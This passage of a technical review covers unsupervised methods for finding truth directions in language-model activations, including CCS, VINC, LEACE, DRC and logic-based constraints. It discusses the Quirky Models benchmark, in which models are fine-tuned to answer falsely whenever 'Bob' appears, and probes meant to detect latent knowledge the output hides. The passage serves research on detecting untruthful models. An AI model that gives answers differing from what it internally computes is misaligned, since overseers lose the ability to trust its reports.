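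This distractor lowered the accuracy of most of the methods the researchers studied by more than 10 percentage points. Neither CCS nor PCA (the same method as CRC-TPC) did noticeably better with cluster normalization than with whole-dataset normalization. The researchers report this result in an appendix and didn't run cluster normalization on their full set of tests, so the finding covers one dataset, one distractor and one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

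The two sets of results partly agree, since Laurito and colleagues had also found almost no gain for CRC-TPC when the distractor was somebody's opinion. They differ on CCS, which gained 21 points on film reviews with Alice but nothing appreciable on maths problems with a professor. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason, since the earlier tests included Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Several other explanations are possible, but all are conjecture.

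The clustering may have failed to find the professor's opinion. Alice's opinion is always the same sentence with one of two words in it, so it could easily produce two clumps in the averaged activations. The professor names a different number in each problem, and the distractor is which of the two solutions that number agrees with. A model can represent this relation without making it prominent enough to form dense clumps. HDBSCAN might then have grouped the problems by something else, such as subject or length. If the professor backs each solution about equally often within a cluster, the distractor's mean is close to zero, so normalization leaves it at full strength.

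The professor's answer may also have changed what the model takes to be correct. The text of a film review shows whether it is favourable, whatever Alice thinks. A maths problem is harder to judge, and the models in the retest had to do so without writing out any working. For a model that can't reliably tell which solution is right, a professor's answer is reasonable evidence. If the model uses it that way, truth and distractor no longer occupy separate directions, unlike in the small example. Removing the distractor then wouldn't recover a correct judgement, because the model never made one.

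A third possibility is that the clusters grouped the pairs by which solution was correct. Both solutions come before the claim, so both members of a pair share this feature, just as they would share the sentiment of a review. This explanation fits the retest less well, because such clustering would more likely have lowered accuracy than left it about the same.

The first two explanations are easy to tell apart. The researchers planted the professor's opinion themselves, so they know which solution it favours in every prompt and can count how often it favours the first solution within each cluster. If it does so about half the time in every cluster, the clustering missed the distractor, and a better clustering algorithm might help. If it does so almost always or almost never in most clusters, the clustering worked and the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in the model's own judgement. Someone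 using the method on real data couldn't run this check, because they wouldn't know what the distractor was.

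## Requiring the same answer across paraphrases

Cluster normalization made almost no difference when the problem was the prompt's wording. A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and elsewhere had already tried to address wording in spring 2023, in a follow-up to CCS. Their probe, VINC, is named for variance, invariance and negative covariance. A successor, VINC-S, can also use labels (the S stands for supervision). The team complained that CCS's results varied so much between runs, datasets and models that getting a good probe could take many attempts.

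This repair adds paraphrase invariance. Someone who is 90% sure that copper conducts electricity should be about 90% sure that electricity can flow through copper. EleutherAI compares this to data augmentation in computer vision, where researchers alter an image without changing what it shows and train the classifier to give the same output. Data augmentation helps when some or all of the images are labeled, and the team hoped paraphrase invariance would help find truth in a language model too.

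### The objective, term by term

VINC generalizes CRC-TPC, which implicitly rewards a direction for having high variance and for giving a statement and its negation opposite scores. VINC gives each reward its own weight and adds a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases.

Suppose there are n questions, each written in k wordings, and each wording has a "Yes" half and a "No" half. Each question then has a group of k "Yes" halves and a group of k "No" halves. Whoever wrote the paraphrases knows which texts belong together, so no algorithm has to find the groups, unlike in cluster normalization. A text's score along a direction w is the dot product of w and the text's activation.

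The variance term, which EleutherAI also calls confidence, uses the average activation of each group. Writing x̄⁺ and x̄⁻ for the averages of a question's positive and negative halves, it measures how much their scores vary from question to question:

confidence = Var(w·x̄⁺) + Var(w·x̄⁻)

The negative covariance term uses the same averages. It is positive when the score of a statement tends to be high where the score of its negation is low:

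negation consistency = −2Cov(w·x̄⁺, w·x̄⁻)

The paraphrase term looks inside the groups. For each question i it takes the variance of the scores over the k wordings, separately for the positive and the negative halves, and averages the result over all questions:

invariance = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Var(scores of i's positive halves) + Var(scores of i's negative halves)]

This can never be above zero, and it equals zero only if every paraphrase of a statement gets the same score.

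VINC-S adds an optional fourth term for when some examples have trusted labels. Up to a constant factor, this term is the squared difference between the average scores of true and false statements. Maximizing it alone gives the direction from the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones, which is a standard supervised probe called difference in means.

The full objective is a weighted sum:

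α·confidence + β·invariance + γ·negation consistency + σ·supervision

None of the weights may be negative. Setting α and γ to 1 and the other two to 0 gives CRC-TPC again, applied to the group averages.

### Why the answer is an eigenvector

Every term in the sum is quadratic in w. For instance, the variance of the scores along w is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The other terms have the same form with different matrices, so the objective is wᵀAw, where A is the weighted sum of the four matrices. Making w longer would inflate the objective without changing the direction, so the length of w has to stay at 1.

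The standard way to maximize wᵀAw under that constraint is to introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of

wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

to zero. This gives 2Aw − 2λw = 0, or Aw = λw, which says that w is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. The objective there is wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

"Largest" here means most positive. Eigenvalues in ordinary PCA are variances, so they can't be negative. But A contains penalty terms, so a direction along which paraphrases disagree strongly could have an eigenvalue of −50 while the best direction has an eigenvalue of 4. Software that returns the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude would then pick the worst direction.

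Since A depends only on the data and the weights, VINC needs no random starting point and can't get stuck in a local optimum. This prevents unstable training except when the two largest eigenvalues are equal. VINC also takes little compute. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) made it the default in *CCS-Lib*, a Python package for unsupervised probing, and describe it as a faster-to-train alternative to CCS.

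The sign ambiguity remains, because if w maximizes wᵀAw, so does −w. Even the supervision term doesn't resolve it, since it squares the gap between true and false. EleutherAI chose the sign afterwards by checking which one gave the higher AUROC on labelled examples, so the unsupervised version still used some labels in these tests.

### What LEACE removes first

Before computing the matrix, EleutherAI applied LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to the activations. LEACE changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. The team used it to remove information about which half of the contrast pair each activation came from and which paraphrase template produced it.

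*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. A linear classifier's average output over a class is its output at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the average outputs are too. The theorem assumes a convex loss, which most standard classifiers use, and under such a loss, variation around the average output can't reduce the average loss.

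The eraser first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which is called whitening. It then projects out the directions in which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]),

where W does the whitening, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions to be erased.

Whole-dataset normalization also gives the positive and negative halves equal means, so by this theorem linear classifiers already can't tell "Yes" from "No" after it. Normalization subtracts a different vector from each class, which preserves the differences within a class. LEACE applies the same map to every text, so it can be used on a new text whose class is unknown, but it removes everything along the erased directions. With five templates it erases at most four directions, a small loss in a space with thousands.

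Templates can still differ after their means are made equal. If a feature is positive for true statements in one wording and negative for true statements in another, it averages to zero in both when labels are balanced, so LEACE does not remove it. The paraphrase penalty has to handle such features.

### An example with two wordings

This example uses a set of yes-no questions, half about science and half about geography. "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions on each topic. Every question comes in two wordings, "Is it true that ...?" and "Would it be correct to say that ...?". Each feature is either +1 or −1. The feature t marks the wording, c the topic, s whether "Yes" is the right answer, and a the answer in that half of the pair. As before, truth is the product sa. All the weights are 1 and there is no supervision.

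| Feature | Positive half | Negative half | Confidence | Negation consistency | Invariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, sa | s | −s | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Topic × answer, ca | c | −c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Topic, c | c | c | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording × answer, ta | t | −t | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Wording × truth, tsa | ts | −ts | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the last row, when "Yes" is right, the positive half has the value +1 in one wording and −1 in the other. The group average is 0, so the feature gets no credit for confidence or negation consistency. The variance is 1 within this group and 1 within the group of negative halves, so the penalty is 2.

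Cluster normalization can't remove this kind of product. CRC-TPC can't reject it either if it treats each wording as a separate pair, because the differences along wording × truth then have a variance of 4, the same as the differences along truth. Such a product could plausibly arise, since a model may represent truth along slightly different directions in the two wordings. The average of the two directions is then the truth feature in the first row, and half their difference is the wording × truth feature in the last row. VINC keeps the average, which is the part the two wordings share.

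The penalty does not rule out topic × answer. A question about copper is still about copper when reworded, so the topic is as stable across paraphrases as truth is. The two tie in the table, so any mixture of them is also optimal. If the topic is twice as strong in the activations, its total is 16, which is higher than truth's. Alice's opinion from the earlier distractor tests would also pass if every paraphrase of a question contained the same opinion. The words "Banana" and "Shed" would pass if the experimenter chose one per question, but not if the experimenter alternated them between the paraphrases. However, an experimenter can deliberately alternate a distractor only after identifying it.

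The zeros in the last two rows also show that averaging over the paraphrases already provides most of the benefit. A feature that depends wholly on the wording has a total of 0 even without the penalty, far below 4. The penalty changes the outcome only when the totals are closer. Suppose the topic × answer feature has strength 3 in one wording and 1 in the other, while truth has a steady strength of 1.9. Averaging gives the topic feature a strength of 2 and a total of 16 before the penalty, against 14.44 for truth. The penalty for variance within the groups lowers the topic feature's total by 2, so truth wins by 14.44 to 14. Adding the paraphrase term to a method that already averages probably won't change its results much.

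### The Quirky Models benchmark

Ordinary question-answering datasets provide little evidence about whether a probe would work on a model that answers falsely. EleutherAI therefore tested VINC-S on a benchmark made for this purpose. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contains "Alice". The same model gives both right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, and the experimenters know which are which.

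The main test trains a probe on easy questions in Alice's contexts and applies it to hard questions in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model only on easy questions where its output is honest, but want to find the answers it has computed to hard questions where its output isn't honest. The score is the AUROC on Bob's hard questions, called the transfer AUROC. A probe that detects what the person named in the prompt would say can do very well on the training data, because Alice is right, and then fail on Bob's questions.

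The task is feasible with labels. Mallen and colleagues found that linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually detected the model's latent knowledge regardless of its output. Their best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

The benchmark is an awkward fit for VINC-S because contrast pairs require an activation at the answer, after the "Yes" or "No", whereas the quirky models were fine-tuned at the last token of the prompt. The probes therefore use activations from a position unlike those used in fine-tuning, which EleutherAI lists as a notable limitation.

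### What the tests found

The team varied the weights of the four terms and tried two ways of making paraphrases. One used assorted templates, and the other put the varied wordings inside a uniform outer template, which they call standardized. It isn't obvious which is better, because paraphrase invariance requires varied wording, which is also a potential distractor.

The next table gives the transfer AUROC with standardized templates, averaged over all layers.

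| Probe | Terms in use | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | confidence with invariance, supervision or both, but no negation consistency | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | supervision only | 0.63 |
| CRC | confidence and negation consistency, equally weighted | 0.611 |

None of these is a good lie detector, given that chance is 0.5. The best settings beat difference in means by less than 0.02, and they were the best of a sweep on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the top score. EleutherAI considers the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful because it produced no evidence that any of the methods generalized predictably better.

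The paraphrase penalty also doesn't explain the 0.648. Every setting that includes the variance term and leaves out negation consistency reaches that score, including those that combine variance with supervision and ignore paraphrase disagreement. The post concludes only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Supervision was also somewhat useful, but no better than the variance term and perhaps marginally worse.

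More surprisingly, among the other terms, variance mattered more than the principled ones. The team had suspected that variance would be useless, because nothing about truth implies that it should vary a lot in the activations. Negation consistency, the logical idea behind CCS, hurt performance when the results were averaged across layers, and adding variance only partly made up for the loss.

These differences mostly vanished at a well-chosen layer. Mallen and colleagues had proposed using the earliest informative layer, the first where the probe's advantage over chance on validation data reaches 95% of its maximum. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.9, this is the first layer to reach 0.88. Every setting that included variance worked well at this layer.

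The way the team scored the probes may explain part of this. For each question, they subtracted the negative half's score from the positive half's and averaged the difference over the paraphrases, which they report had a large effect. Suppose training produces a direction that scores a text as 10c + sa, where c is the topic and the smaller term, sa, is the truth. The topic is the same in both halves, so it cancels and leaves a difference of 2s, and the probe answers every question correctly. Scoring by differences therefore supplies much of the negation constraint at test time, and averaging over paraphrases supplies some of the invariance. Training terms that reward the same properties have less to add. The scoring method doesn't explain why negation consistency did harm, and the team gives no reason in the post.

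### Other tests of paraphrases

EleutherAI cites a second negative result, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose first author, Collin Burns, also led the original work on CCS. In its experiments, a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's labels, to test how far it can surpass the weaker model. In one variant, the strong model rephrased each input, and an extra loss pushed it to give both versions the same answer. This brought no improvement on a selection of language datasets.

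The citation is accurate, but the result is weaker evidence than it may seem. It takes up two sentences, with no figures, in an appendix on methods that mostly didn't help, and the researchers warn that they hadn't tuned these methods optimally. They were also fine-tuning whole models on a teacher's labels, rather than looking for a direction without labels. Findings from one setting may not hold in the other. The same appendix reports that simple losses rewarding confident predictions helped linear probes in preliminary tests, but generally did worse than the paper's main method in fine-tuning. A teacher that is wrong about copper is probably wrong about it in every wording, so requiring agreement between paraphrases would do little to expose the teacher's errors.

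Farquhar and colleagues compared one prompt template with several and found no systematic gain from using several. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, a single template was slightly worse for two of the three models and no different for the third. On film reviews with Chinchilla, a single template was slightly better and its results varied less between seeds. It was also slightly better on DBpedia with T5-11B, and the other results were about the same. These comparisons test the effect of pooling templates, which the original CCS experiments had done, but they don't test the paraphrase penalty. When CCS is trained on nine templates, its loss is computed separately for each contrast pair and doesn't compare different wordings of a question.

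Later work suggests that the problem VINC was meant to solve is real. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports results for an honesty direction trained on the original TruthfulQA questions in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 in its own domain but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Swapping individual words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The models had been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, which may have tied the direction to the exact text of the questions, so the fall might not be as steep for a truth direction in an ordinary model.

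*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested more broadly, across four model families and four datasets. It measured how well a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own stated judgement separated true from false statements as the statements came to look less like the model's pre-training text. The separation depended on superficial resemblance to that text. This suggests that the model may lack a stable truth feature, rather than the probe merely picking the wrong direction. The paraphrase penalty can favour a stable truth feature over an unstable one, but it can't create a stable one.

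The method assumes that a model resembles a coherent believer, who assigns the same credence to a claim however it is phrased. EleutherAI thinks this is more likely to be true of future, more capable models, and that paraphrase invariance is therefore worth trying again. That expectation is reasonable, and none of the results above settles whether the assumption holds for today's strongest models. But a model that is perfectly coherent across paraphrases would also represent topics, opinions and popular beliefs coherently, so the penalty would rule out very few features other than truth.

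### Rewording and changing the speaker

Paraphrase invariance may not fix prompt dependence in general. In the TruthfulQA experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, accuracy differed between the default, literal and professor prompts, and it is not obvious that a good probe should give the same answer under all three.

Perhaps the answer should stay the same across paraphrases, but the prompts aren't all paraphrases of each other. "True or false?" and "Is this answer true or false?" mean the same thing, but the professor prompt adds a person with particular standards and presents what follows as that person's responses. A text-predicting model can reasonably give different answers after it, especially to questions about popular misconceptions. This isn't the same kind of incoherence as believing a claim in one phrasing and doubting it in another.

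One could still put the default and professor prompts in the same group, so that the penalty applies when their answers disagree. Suppose 20% of the questions concern misconceptions, and on those the speaker in the default prompt repeats the myth while the professor rejects it. A feature for "what this speaker would say" then gives the same answer under both prompts on 80% of the questions and opposite answers on the rest. With the weights from the earlier example, the group averages contribute 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to its score and the penalty subtracts 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, for a total of 2.8. If the model has a feature that tracks the facts under both prompts, that feature scores 4.

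A feature that tracks popular opinion under both prompts also gets 4. It is just as stable when the speaker changes and flips just as cleanly between a statement and its negation, but it differs from the facts on the questions where the choice matters. The penalty can rule out a feature that follows the speaker, but it doesn't favor the professor's answer over the popular one.

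## Rewriting the training objective

The CCS loss squares the outputs of a sigmoid function, and it is hard to tell from the formula which directions the loss will favour. Two groups of researchers tried to work this out and then target the right property directly. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) introduces an alternative loss with an adjustable trade-off. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) solves for the direction with linear algebra instead of gradient descent.

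### The midpoint-displacement loss

Let A and B again be the scores of the positive and negative halves of a pair along a direction θ, which here has length 1. CCS rewards outputs that are far apart, so one would expect it to look for a large difference A − B. But the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Scores of 8 and 5 become outputs of 0.9997 and 0.993, which are almost equal, whereas scores of 1.5 and −1.5 become 0.82 and 0.18. The sum A + B therefore has to be small as well. The midpoint-displacement (MD) loss trades off the two aims:

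loss = λ·E[(A + B)²] − (1 − λ)·E[(A − B)²]

The user sets λ somewhere between 0 and 1. Since normalization has already made the average scores zero, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing

(1 − 2λ)[Var(A) + Var(B)] − 2Cov(A, B).

At λ = 0, this loss gives CRC-TPC. At λ = 0.5 the variance term disappears, and above 0.5 the loss penalizes variance. Fry and colleagues minimized the loss by gradient descent, although a quadratic objective like this one has an eigenvector solution, as VINC does.

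They tested the loss on five datasets (IMDb and Amazon reviews, BoolQ, news topics, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another). The activations came from GPT-Neo, DeBERTa, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, with 600 training and 400 test examples per dataset. They set λ twice, once to match the directions CCS finds and once to maximize training accuracy. Cosine similarity in the table is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

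| Probe | Mean accuracy | Mean cosine similarity to CCS probes |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| MD, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| MD, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| CRC-TPC | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Supervised | 86.7% | 0.36 |

A similarity of 0.63 is very high for vectors with about a thousand dimensions, and CCS probes only reach 0.78 with each other. The matching λ was always between 0.90 and 0.99, so CCS seems to depend mostly on whether the two scores cancel and only a little on how far apart they are.

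The gain of 4.5 points over CCS is less impressive than it looks. Choosing λ for accuracy requires labels, as the researchers acknowledge, and anyone with 600 labelled examples could train the supervised probe instead. About four fifths of the gain also comes from three of the twenty combinations of dataset and activations. In all three, the search selected λ = 0, where the new loss is CRC-TPC. Fry and colleagues conclude that the exact loss isn't essential and that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS.

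### Are the outputs probabilities?

Fry and colleagues also suggest no longer reading CCS outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, the probe trained on UnifiedQA's decoder got 97.8% of the answers right even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. The probe trained on the encoder gave much more confident outputs but was right 52.3% of the time.

This is possible because the answer depends only on which output is larger. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which happens exactly when A is greater than B. A pair with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same answer as a pair with 0.99 and 0.01.

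Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that, for a given direction, the length of θ alone sets the confidence. Scores of 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the length of θ changes these outputs to 0.95 and 0.05 without changing any answers. When the two scores in each pair are exact opposites, a longer θ always lowers the CCS loss, so the confidence depends partly on training time.

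Linear probes can be well calibrated. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that probes trained with labels are, meaning that answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that predicts whether a model's forecast will prove correct. The probe's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote in its answers. Training with labels ties the length of θ to how often the probe is right, and nothing in CCS does this.

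One can also use labels to calibrate a probe's scores after training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, but warns that calibration alone doesn't show that the results are the model's own credences. I think that warning matters even more for CCS, where it's unclear which feature the probe has found.

The length of θ can't explain every failure of confidence, though. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political claims that have no factual answer, and scored both with the same probes on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would spread the maths scores widely and keep the political scores near the middle. For every unsupervised method they tried, including CCS and PCA, the maths problems accounted for less than 60% of the variance in an equal mixture, where 50% would mean no difference in spread.

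### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem instead began by asking why CCS needs its confidence term. The usual explanation is that the term rules out a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If so, one could drop the term and block that solution in other ways.

The experiments used layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, five datasets on which CCS works well, and 30 random seeds. With only the confidence term, mean accuracies ranged from 81% to 100%, close to those with the full loss. With only the consistency term, they fell to between 60% and 70%. Fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training data don't vary at all should have blocked the trivial solution, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 74%.

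Schouten and Bloem explain that consistency means little along a direction where the activations hardly vary. All the scores there are near zero, so all the outputs are near 0.5 and each pair adds up to roughly one. The confidence term steers CCS away from such directions by favouring high variance. Schouten and Bloem consider this a crude fix, because it also favours high variance when truth is only weakly represented in the activations. They argue that the goal should be relative contrast consistency, where the sum of the two scores is small compared with the scores themselves.

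An example with four contrast pairs in two dimensions shows the difference. The first number in each activation mostly tracks truth, with some noise. The second is a faint feature that has the same value in both halves of a pair, so it can't distinguish a statement from its negation.

| Pair | Positive half | Negative half | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 0.1) | (−1.5, 0.1) | (1, 0.2) |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.1) | (−2.5, −0.1) | (−1, −0.2) |
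| 3 | (−1.5, −0.1) | (2.5, −0.1) | (1, −0.2) |
| 4 | (−2.5, 0.1) | (1.5, 0.1) | (−1, 0.2) |

The mean squared sum is 1 along the truth direction and 0.04 along the faint one, so the faint direction is better by absolute consistency. It also has the lower original consistency loss, 0.0025 against 0.011. But the scores are much larger along the truth direction. The mean squares of the positive and negative scores add up to 8.5 there and 0.02 along the faint direction. Dividing the mean squared sum by these totals gives 0.12 for the truth direction and 2 for the faint one, so the truth direction is better by relative consistency.

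The full CCS loss also gets this example right because of its confidence term. But if the truth direction were ten times fainter, that direction's confidence loss would rise from 0.006 to 0.19, while its ratio would stay at 0.12.

### From consistency to an eigenproblem

To turn this idea into a calculation, let the rows of the matrix X⁺ be the normalized positive halves and the rows of X⁻ be the negative halves. Let C = X⁺ + X⁻, and let X be X⁺ and X⁻ stacked vertically.

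1. Perfect consistency requires σ(θ·x⁺) = 1 − σ(θ·x⁻), where σ is the sigmoid. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this means θ·x⁺ = −θ·x⁻, or θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0. The sigmoid has dropped out.
2. The total squared violation over all pairs is θᵀCᵀCθ, and the total squared score is θᵀXᵀXθ.
3. Subtracting the second from the first makes the violation relative: θᵀ(CᵀC − XᵀX)θ.
4. Multiplying out CᵀC gives X⁺ᵀX⁺ + X⁻ᵀX⁻ + X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺. The first two terms are XᵀX, so they cancel and leave M = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺.
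5. The unit vector that minimizes θᵀMθ is the eigenvector of M with the most negative eigenvalue.

Schouten and Bloem call this difference-relative contrast (DRC). In the example, it averages 1 − 8.5 = −7.5 per pair for truth and 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 for the faint feature. Since θᵀMθ is twice the sum of the products AB, DRC is the same as the MD loss at λ = 0.5 and as VINC's negation term used alone.

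DRC is also closely related to contrast-consistent reflection, an earlier method proposed by Schouten and colleagues, which looks for a mirror plane that maps each negative half onto its positive half. Measuring the error by squared distance turns that method into DRC.

The second version, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides instead of subtracting. Setting the derivative of θᵀCᵀCθ / θᵀXᵀXθ to zero gives

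CᵀCθ = ωXᵀXθ,

a generalized eigenproblem whose eigenvalue ω is the ratio itself. It is 0 when the scores in each pair are exact opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are identical. RRC picks the direction with the smallest ω.

Among features that flip cleanly, DRC still favors strong ones, because tripling a feature's strength multiplies its DRC value by nine. RRC ignores strength entirely, so many useless directions can have a ratio of exactly zero. This happens because a linear probe can usually fit any set of answers when there are more dimensions than texts.

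*An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) uses a similar ratio to separate signal from noise, but mixes the identity matrix into the denominator. Doing the same here, with the differences in the numerator, would give a range of methods from CRC-TPC to RRC, including compromises between the two.

Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find two different directions, one that best separates true from false and one along which moving an activation makes the model treat a true statement as false. These can differ when another feature lies at an angle to truth. But starting from the differences instead of the sums only reverses the order of the eigenvectors, so both calculations give the same direction.

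### Accuracy without random seeds

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, using activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table shows some of the results, with the range for CCS over 30 seeds. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, SNLI contains statements about pictures, and COPA contains questions about which cause or effect of an event is more likely.

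| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, answer | 94, 94, 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Amazon, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| City locations, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
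| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The new methods match CCS on datasets where CCS is reliable. When CCS's results depend on the seed, the new methods score between its best and worst runs, sometimes below the median. They have no seed, so their results don't vary between runs as CCS's do on EntailmentBank, where one run scored 48%. They score near chance on COPA and RTE.

DRC improves most clearly on CRC-TPC at the full stop. On statements about city locations, CRC-TPC's first principal component is 51% accurate and its second is 97% accurate, so truth was represented there, but something else varied more. DRC ignores such a feature, however much it varies, if its scores for the two halves of a contrast pair aren't opposites.

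### Reading the eigenvalues

Solving an eigenproblem gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how contrast-consistent it is. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be well separated from the rest. This is the case for the Amazon reviews, but for SNLI the eigenvalues are spread out. In general, they are more spread out on the datasets where CCS is unreliable.

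Two eigenvalues stand out on COPA. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For instance, after "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him", regardless of which was more likely. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

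This diagnosis is useful, but a person had to recognize sentiment, and labels were needed to confirm that the second direction tracked the right answer. The diagnosis also isn't unique to the new method, since the second principal component of the ordinary differences scores 71% on the same data.

The list of directions also lets a user study several variables at once. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city's location, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Adding up all four versions cancels whatever changes among them, so DRC can search for several directions along which the sum is relatively small. Equivalently, it can use the differences between all six pairs of versions.

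The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third tracked whether "not" was present. This result replicates a finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth and negation share a small subspace. It also separates two features that an ordinary contrast pair can confuse, since adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but doesn't change whether the country it names is the right one.

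### The same wrong answer every time

Neither paper includes a test with a planted distractor. Fry and colleagues used only standard datasets. Schouten and Bloem came across a distractor by accident, sentiment in COPA, and DRC ranked it first.

The algebra suggests that DRC and RRC are unlikely to help with "Banana" and "Shed". The combination of word and answer has exactly opposite values in the two halves of a pair, so its relative consistency is perfect. DRC favors this combination whenever it is stronger than truth. RRC ranks the two equally when both are clean, but with any noise it favors the cleaner one, which could easily be the combination.

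Results for the older methods support the same conclusion. CRC-TPC is the MD loss at λ = 0, and CCS behaves roughly like the MD loss with λ near 1. Canavan and colleagues tested both on LIAR, a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. Both methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even with prompts about accuracy. An intermediate λ might do better, but finding it would require labels.

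A closed-form solution cures unstable training, which makes results easier to reproduce, but it also removes a warning sign. When CCS probes split into two groups, as in the random-word experiment, anyone comparing the seeds can see that the data contain two candidates. With DRC, a user would have to notice a second large eigenvalue, and if the distractor is much stronger than truth, only the first eigenvalue will be large, as it is for a clean dataset.

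## Adding logical constraints beyond negation

A feature that combines a prompt's last word, such as "Banana", with the answer can flip between the halves of a contrast pair as cleanly as truth does. But truth also obeys rules besides negation. "Copper conducts electricity and Paris is in Spain" is true only if both parts are true, while the same sentence with "or" needs only one true part. If one statement entails another, the first can't be true while the second is false. When several options exclude each other, at most one of them is true. A truth probe should also satisfy these rules, and a probe that has learned the last-word feature probably won't.

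### Which end means "true"

Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions to resolve the sign ambiguity. Suppose a probe puts two statements, A and B, at opposite ends of its axis. If the axis represents truth, one statement is true and the other is false, so "A and B" is false, and the end where the probe puts it is the "false" end. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate conjunctions.

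The test works only on pairs with one true and one false member. The table lists the four possible cases and what happens to each when "true" and "false" swap places.

| A, B | A and B | A or B | After the swap: A, B | A and B | A or B | Still logical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | true | false, false | false | false | yes |
| true, false | false | true | false, true | true | false | no |
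| false, true | false | true | true, false | true | false | no |
| false, false | false | false | true, true | true | true | yes |

In the second and third rows, the swap makes a conjunction true although one of its parts is false. In the other two rows, the swapped labels are as consistent as the originals, so they don't help determine the sign. Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere is equivalent to exchanging "and" and "or", which give different results only when one part is true and the other is false.

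One mixed pair is enough to determine the sign if the probe makes no mistakes. If the probe puts the conjunction at the right end 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 mixed pairs gets the sign right about 98% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, though. For example, a probe might place all compound sentences towards one end because they are long and odd, and the vote would then be unanimous but possibly wrong. Testing "A or B" as well would catch this, because both compounds would land at the same end when they should be at opposite ends.

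### Searching for a concept by its shape

*Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023), written by Hänni for a team that included Laurito, turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. A concept's shape is the set of relations its values satisfy. The researcher writes down these relations and looks for a feature of the model that satisfies them, which requires fewer assumptions about the model's thinking than using labels does.

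Hänni compares this to Ramsification, a way of giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. For example, given the claims that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you and that electrons cause lightning, one picks the meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make the claims as true as possible. Some convoluted meaning could fit the claims perfectly, so Hänni suggests searching only among the features that a trained model has learned, since these are more likely to be natural concepts.

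The recipe has four steps:

1. List relations that the concept satisfies. Many of them connect its values on a group of related inputs, such as a statement and its negation.
2. Rewrite each relation as an expression that equals zero when the relation holds. For negation this is 1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻).
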